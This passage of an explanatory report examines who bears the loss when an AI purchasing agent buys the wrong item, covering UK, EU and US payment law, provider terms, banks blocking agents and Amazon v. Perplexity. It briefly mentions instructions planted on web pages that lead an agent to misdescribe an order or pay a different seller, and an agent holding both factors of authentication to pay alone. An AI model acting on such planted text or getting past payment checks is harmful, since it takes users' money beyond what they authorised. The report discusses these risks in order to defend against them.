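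| The £480 valve | The same limits, with the engineer confirming the code and the officer approving the payment |
| Non-refundable item, new seller or subscription | Approval at any price, with the terms shown in the request |
| Order above the month's remaining budget | Approval from someone with authority to raise the budget |

The controller should use the supplier's own data to decide which row an order belongs to. The agent should not be able to make this decision. It could describe a subscription as a cheap returnable part, either by mistake or because of instructions on a web page. If the return terms or the renewal date are missing, the controller should send the order to the officer.

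## Who is answerable when the agent buys the wrong thing?

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user usually bears the loss. The seller has delivered what the order listed, the bank has made a payment that looked valid, and the agent's provider has probably limited its liability by contract.

Suppose the engineer asked for the VX-204M valve, the agent ordered the VX-204N, and the finance officer approved the £480 payment without noticing. The mistake costs the firm £30 if it can return the valve and at least £480 if it can't. Whether the firm can recover any of the money depends mostly on what went wrong.

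| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sent a different part from the one on the order | The supplier | It broke the contract |
| The agent ordered a different part from the one in the request | The firm, unless it has a claim against the provider | The supplier and the bank did what the order said |
| The request only said "replacement valve" | The firm | The agent had no clear instruction to depart from |
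| A thief used the firm's card number | The bank or the seller | The firm never agreed to the payment |
| Planted text made the agent pay a different seller | Unsettled | The firm had let the agent pay, but not for this |

In the second case, English law gives the firm little recourse against the supplier. The firm let its software place orders, so the contract generally binds it. An exception applies if the supplier knew that the order contained a mistake about its terms, such as 480 valves instead of one. Also, under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, a buyer who tells the seller what the goods are for, and reasonably relies on the seller's judgement, can expect them to suit that purpose. An agent that gives the machine's model number and asks the supplier to confirm that the part fits may therefore shift the risk to the supplier.

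### US payment rules

US law separates disputes with the bank from disputes with the agent's provider. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026, republished by Mondaq) treats disputes with the bank as largely settled. A customer who gives their login details to another person or to software is responsible for the resulting transactions. The main exceptions are when the customer had told the bank that the permission had ended, or when the bank broke its own security procedures.

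Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer started "without actual authority" and that gave the consumer no benefit (quoted in Aguilar, 2024). If the consumer gave the agent their credentials, the law presumes that the consumer authorised the transfer, even if the agent exceeded its instructions.

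For consumers' credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z use a broader test, under which a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the cardholder allowed, and implied authority covers what normally goes with that permission. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that the agent may act. Goodwin argues that this could cover an agent that goes beyond its instructions, since the shop sees only a customer's valid card.

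The difference matters because both laws limit what consumers lose to unauthorised payments. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual limits at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. The bank refunds the rest and may then recover it from the seller through a chargeback, which reverses the card payment. The seller can contest the chargeback by showing that the customer authorised the purchase, so signed mandates could become important evidence.

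Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the agent ordered a VX-204N by mistake and the supplier delivered one, the second ground does not apply, because the delivery was as agreed. A consumer who refuses the parcel has a better argument, because they did not accept the goods. Goodwin expects some people to claim a failed delivery when they simply dislike the agent's choice, and expects sellers to bear most of the cost.

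Firms have fewer of these protections. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. The Truth in Lending Act's cap on liability for unauthorised use extends to business credit cards, but the right to dispute a delivery generally doesn't. For those disputes, a firm has to rely on the card network's rules.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies when a US firm pays by bank transfer. The firm and the bank can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to an officer's phone. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the firm, even if nobody authorised it. An agent that holds both the password and the code can therefore commit the firm to any payment the account allows.

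### The contract with the agent's provider

None of these laws establishes whether the provider must compensate a user whose agent went beyond its instructions. US courts must apply general principles of contract and agency law case by case, based on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and any surviving records.

Nobody can list every condition in advance. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the passenger's stated requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider can answer that the agent obeyed every instruction. The same dispute could arise over the valve, since it is obvious to the engineer that the valve must fit the machine, but the request may not include that condition.

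Providers write the contracts and settle these questions in their own favour. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) describes one large provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. According to Wagman, OpenAI's wallet terms leave delivery and returns to the sellers and keep the existing process for disputing card charges. Neither route covers a purchase that was authorised and delivered but wrong.

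Even if the agent's provider accepts some liability, the contract may not cover the full price of a wrong order. If a firm pays £20 a month for its agent and the contract limits claims to a year's fees, the firm can recover at most £240, half the price of the valve.

A senior New York enforcement attorney has warned that terms of service might not fully protect a provider whose agent mishandles users' money (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*). The attorney suggested that consumers might sue under product liability law, which makes manufacturers answerable for defective products. No court seems to have tested that argument in a case about a wrong purchase, and courts are often reluctant to apply product liability to purely financial losses.

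In Britain, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a business that supplies a service to use reasonable care and skill. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts reject some unreasonable exclusions of liability, including in standard contracts between businesses. A British firm could argue that a careful provider would check the basket against a written product code before paying. But the 1977 Act may not help if the law of a US state governs the contract, and few firms would go to court over £480.

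The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026, would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. It would not fill this gap either, because buying the wrong valve isn't hacking.

### The UK and EU position

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. The customer may have to bear the first £35. They bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they deliberately or through gross negligence failed to protect their security details. A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, even if the agent bought the wrong item.

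The bank can't prove consent just by showing that someone used the card. But only consumers, charities and micro-enterprises are guaranteed this protection and the £35 cap. A micro-enterprise has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. Larger firms can agree to give up both protections, so a firm with 30 employees should read its bank's terms before it gives an agent a card.

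Strong customer authentication makes it harder for an agent to pay alone. For most online payments, the bank has to check two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The approval must also be tied to the amount and the recipient, so if the total rises from £480 to £495 after the officer approves it, the approval should no longer work.

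The officer's fingerprint, like a signed mandate, shows that the firm agreed to the payment, not that the agent chose the right valve. Payments that can be exempt from this check include some low-risk payments, payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted, and those made through secure corporate payment systems. An agent may be able to make these payments without anyone approving the purchase. A firm that gives the agent both the password and the codes from the officer's phone defeats the check, and the bank may call that gross negligence.

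Consumers have two other protections that the firm probably lacks. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, which would undo many of an agent's mistakes. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 also lets them claim from a credit card company when a seller breaks a contract for an item costing more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A limited company has neither right, and the card claim wouldn't help with the wrong valve anyway, because the supplier didn't break the contract.

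Since Britain's main digital regulators apply existing law to agents, the loss stays where the payment rules and the contracts already put it.

The EU's rules resemble the UK's because both come from the second Payment Services Directive, though the EU caps the customer's share of the loss at €50 and the UK at £35. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to replace that directive with a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. The old directive still governs payments in late 2026 because the new rules have a transition period. The reform makes banks bear more of the losses from certain frauds, but this doesn't cover purchases an agent makes by mistake.

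A revised EU directive on product liability covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes damage to property used solely for business and purely financial losses, such as a wasted £480. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

### Does the AI Act require a person to oversee the agent?

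The EU's AI Act almost certainly doesn't require human oversight of an agent that buys machine parts. Article 14 requires that people can oversee an AI system, understand its limits and stop it, but only if the Act classes the system as high-risk. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, education, policing and decisions about people's credit, but not ordinary purchasing.

An agent that orders valves is not on the list of high-risk uses, but the same software probably would be if the firm used it to rank job applicants. The duty for listed uses was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

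Even for a high-risk system, the duty would only require the firm to put a person in a position to intervene, and wouldn't decide who pays for the wrong valve.

### Banks that refuse agents

US banks have responded to the uncertainty by blocking agents or changing their terms. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* covers one week in October 2026, after Meta launched its Muse assistant. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab said they would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts. Schwab was already blocking 10 to 20 attempts to move clients' money each week. All three either let outside services read account data or are developing a way for them to do so.

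Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk. Its new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. Customers accept the terms by continuing to use the bank's online services after 24 November, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. JPMorgan's agreement will have a similar clause from 1 January 2027. Citizens and PNC have also declined responsibility for outside agents, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers would bear the loss even if someone hacked the agent.

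That last claim is the most doubtful. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that a bank's terms don't automatically override federal consumer protection. A customer who gives an agent their password has arguably authorised its mistakes, but it is much harder to argue that they authorised a thief who took control of the agent. A firm has a weaker case than a consumer, because Article 4A lets the bank rely on the agreed security procedure.

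An agent that uses a customer's password is a security problem for banks because it looks just like the customer, has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

Banks also have a commercial reason to refuse. An agent could move idle money from a current account that pays about 0.1% to an alternative that pays 3.3% to 5%, so a customer with $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of about $10. One estimate in the National Law Review's update puts the cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Customers have reason to be a little sceptical when banks present the blocks purely as protection.

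A purchasing firm can limit its losses by keeping the agent away from its main account. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to set up a separate account with a limited balance. Even if the bank treats everything the agent does as authorised, the firm can lose no more than that balance from the account, as long as the account has no overdraft.

### Shops that refuse agents, and Amazon v. Perplexity

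A shop can also put the risk on the agent's user or refuse the agent. Target's customer agreement now treats purchases made through agents as authorised by the customer. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent breached Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

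Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up, tests whether a shop can use anti-hacking law to keep agents out. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional shopping agent. The agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Comet does not signal that the agent is in use, which makes the agent harder for Amazon to block.

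Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily banned Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeal ruling on whether agents may enter online platforms for their users.

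The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Act applies to a person who enters a computer without permission, and the judges treated the agent as a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer but never directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had accessed them. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime.

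Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reads the ruling as suggesting that developers aren't automatically responsible for what their agents do. That is reasonable for hacking law, but it doesn't settle who pays for a bad purchase. The Ninth Circuit judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence. They also noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms with users. If other courts adopted the same reasoning, a supplier whose terms ban agents could hold the firm to that ban even if nobody there had read it.

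Amazon then asked the full appeal court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported in August. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal court.

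Perplexity asked the trial judge to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Eslinger reported on 1 December that the judge had dismissed some claims but let those about iPhones and iPads proceed (2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon has not yet proved those claims.

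A firm can avoid most of this trouble by asking its regular suppliers in writing whether they accept orders from an agent. The firm then finds out about any refusal before the agent pays, rather than when the supplier closes the account with an order outstanding.

### Should the provider or the user pay?

The best argument for making providers pay is that they can often prevent the mistake at the lowest cost. A provider can add a product-code check once for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to build their own. Wagman suggests settling in advance that liability falls on whoever can prevent the mistake at the lowest cost, and compares this with the introduction of chip cards. The card industry made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain fraud losses, which gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade.

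The provider chooses the model, tests it and usually holds the most detailed logs. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York attorney thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

The user, however, decides what to delegate and often knows things that the provider can't. Typing "VX-204M" instead of "replacement valve" takes perhaps ten seconds, or about 13p of an employee's time at £48 an hour. If the provider always paid for mistakes, the firm would have less reason to be specific, and some users would blame the agent for purchases they had come to regret. Firms already answer for work they delegate to employees, and Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues argue in *Does Your AI Need a Boss?* that delegating it to AI doesn't reduce a company's legal duties.

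Making providers pay would also raise prices. If an agent gets 10% of £480 orders wrong and the wrong items can't be returned, a provider that covered the losses would have to charge about £48 more per order. That is four times the cost of the 15 minutes a colleague would spend placing it. If the items could be returned for a £30 fee, the extra charge would be only £3. But the firm using the agent already bears these losses, though they don't appear on the provider's bill. If the price included them, the firm could see which orders are worth giving to the agent, and providers whose agents make fewer mistakes would benefit.

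A fair division of the loss would depend on what the user's request specified. If it specified VX-204M and the agent ordered VX-204N, the provider should pay, because its software could have compared the two codes, but the user's firm should pay if the request only said "replacement valve". Text planted on a web page to mislead the agent is a harder case, though the provider can usually defend against it better than a small firm can.

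No general rule in the US, the UK or the EU divides the loss in this way, so a firm that wants this protection has to negotiate it. It should ask for compensation when an order contradicts a written product code, quantity or price limit, and when the agent pays twice for the same order. The limit on claims should be higher than the largest order the agent may place. The firm should also be able to obtain the logs, because it may be unable to prove what the agent did without them. A small customer may not get any of these terms. If so, it should give the agent only orders that it can return or afford to lose.
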